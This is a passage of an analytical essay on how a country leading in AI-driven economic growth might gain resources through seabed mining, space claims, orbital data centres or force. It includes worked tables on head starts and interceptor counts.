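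Seabed mining would supply modest amounts of metal at first. The Metals Company's 2025 plan forecasts an average of 97,000 tonnes of nickel, 70,000 tonnes of copper and 7,400 tonnes of cobalt a year once its mine is fully running. That is more than three-quarters of the cobalt Americans use and over two-fifths of the nickel, but only 3% of the copper. The nodules also need refining, and countries that accept the International Seabed Authority's rules could refuse to do it. Seabed mining would reduce the power of countries with nickel and cobalt mines, but a leader without refineries would still depend on whoever had them.

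### Claiming space

Davidson argues in a piece published by Forethought that a country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured the rest could produce vastly more than everyone on the planet, which could make a temporary lead on Earth permanent.

Davidson is much less sure that a modest lead would be enough, and leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of space, especially if its rivals realised that letting it take everything would leave them helpless. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to leave their territory alone. It might also win far more than its share by arriving first.

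Shulman gives a reason to expect the first country to reach resources in space to keep them. If robots there doubled in number twelve times in a year, a country with a one-year head start would have 4,096 times its original number when its rivals began. It could already have machines on the Moon and all the asteroids, and its rivals would be too weak to remove them even after copying the technology.

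The two positions are compatible, because the outcome depends on how many doublings occur during the head start. Suppose each side sends equipment into space in proportion to its output on Earth, and both fleets then double at the same rate until nothing is left to claim. A country with 60% of world output would get these shares.

| Leader's head start in space, in doublings | Leader's share of space |
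|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2.6 | 90% |
| 6 | 99% |
| 12 | 99.98% |

Reaching 99% would take six months if the fleets doubled every month. It would take six years if they doubled every year, which would give rivals plenty of time to respond. Travel time would slow the fastest cases. NASA's Dawn probe took almost four years to reach the asteroid Vesta, and even much faster ships would take months, so a lead of a few weeks would secure little beyond the Moon.

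The law gives rivals limited protection, because a country could take all the resources in space that others might use while obeying the letter of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. The treaty forbids states to claim territory in space but doesn't clearly forbid them to use what they mine there, and American law has let citizens own such material since 2015.

Companies are planning to put computers in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant and there are no nearby residents to object. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia AI chip in November 2025. The same month, Google said it would launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres.

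These plans are still a long way from capturing the resources of the solar system. Musk has suggested that satellites could provide 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne. At that rate, 100 GW would weigh a million tonnes, and launching it in a year would take 27 flights a day by a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. The metal would also come from mines on Earth. Orbital data centres would save a leader land and let it shed heat directly into space, but their number could grow without supplies from Earth only if robots could mine and build in space too. Until then, the growth of industry in space would depend on launches, and the country with the best rockets would have the advantage.

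### Taking resources by force

A leader might take the resources it needs by force. Shulman thinks a large enough lead would make this possible even against a nuclear power. The technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War was only a few decades, yet Iraq's losses were hundreds of times those of the American-led coalition. An economy thousands of times larger than before could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and send tiny drones to find and sabotage nuclear weapons before launch. Because the drones would need no human operators, the leader could have hundreds or thousands of them for every person on Earth. Shulman suggests that the leader might disarm a country one or two years behind with few casualties on either side, which would remove much of the moral restraint on an attack.

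China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. If it launched all of them against a missile defence with a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one getting through would still be about 45%. To cut that chance to 1%, the defence could miss only one warhead in 60,000. That would take 16 interceptors per warhead, or about 10,000 in all, if each interceptor had a 50% chance of hitting, independently of the others.

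An economy that had doubled several times could easily afford 10,000 interceptors. The weak assumption is that each interceptor's chance of missing is independent of the others'. Decoys that fooled one interceptor would probably fool all sixteen aimed at the same warhead, and interceptors couldn't stop a bomb hidden in a ship. The leader also couldn't test the whole system against a real attack, and it would have to be very sure the defense would work to risk losing several cities for a supply of copper.

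A rival that saw such a defence coming might also strike, or threaten to, before the defence was ready. Shulman accepts that the prospect of one bloc pulling ahead could be dangerous in itself. He expects each side to fear becoming helpless more than it would enjoy dominating the other, which leaves room for agreements that both prefer to a race. He thinks governments would have to make these agreements and set up ways to verify them well before anyone knew who was winning.

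Nuclear deterrence protects a country's own territory much better than it protects unclaimed resources. A nuclear power can credibly threaten to use its weapons if an enemy invades, but the same threat would be less credible over an asteroid or a patch of the Pacific. A leader could therefore take unclaimed resources piece by piece, none of them worth a nuclear war, and leave its rivals' territory alone. Shulman notes that many people would have fewer moral objections to this than to conquest.

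Countries with minerals but no nuclear weapons depend on their allies to defend them. When Iraq occupied Kuwait and its oilfields in August 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. The retreating soldiers set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters did not put out the last one until November 1991. An economy that doubled every year would have lost most of a doubling waiting for that oil. Robots might repair such damage faster, but a mine's owners could also use them to wreck the mine more thoroughly.

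If the United States were the leader, several of the most attractive targets would be its own allies, such as Australia and Canada. Seizing their mines instead of buying the ore could break up the alliance and end the American side's majority of world output. Force makes more sense for a leader that already produces nearly everything, but by then it might get what it wanted with an offer or a threat.

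### How long the opportunity lasts

A leader gets the largest share of new resources if it can reach them when its lead is greatest. In the earlier example, two countries have the same ceiling and the leader starts two years before its rival. If new resources came within reach at a given moment, and each country took them in proportion to its output, the leader would get these shares.

| New resources open at end of year | Leader's share, doubling every year | Leader's share, each doubling half as long |
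|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 80% | 98% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 7 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 50% | 50% |

With annual doubling, a delay of a few months reduces the leader's share by a few percentage points at most. With accelerating growth, a leader that could mine asteroids after three and a half years would get nearly everything, while one that took six months longer would get half.

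The resources a leader can reach soonest are also the smallest. A data centre in the Gulf takes about two years to build and relieves a shortage of power. A new mine now takes about 16 years, which is far too long unless robots can build much faster. No one has yet mined the deep seabed commercially or mined anything in space. A leader might need foreign land and ore to keep growing until it could reach the larger resources of the seabed and space.

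A leader would have to secure foreign resources early, while it still had something that hosts could get nowhere else. The UAE gave up its AI ties with China because the best chips were American. If China's chips became as good, the UAE could invite both countries to bid for its land and power. A leader that had doubled its resource ceiling by renting foreign land would keep that advantage only as long as its hosts preferred it to a rival. Using resources in space would not require a host's consent, so a leader that reached them first could keep them even after its rivals had caught up in everything else.
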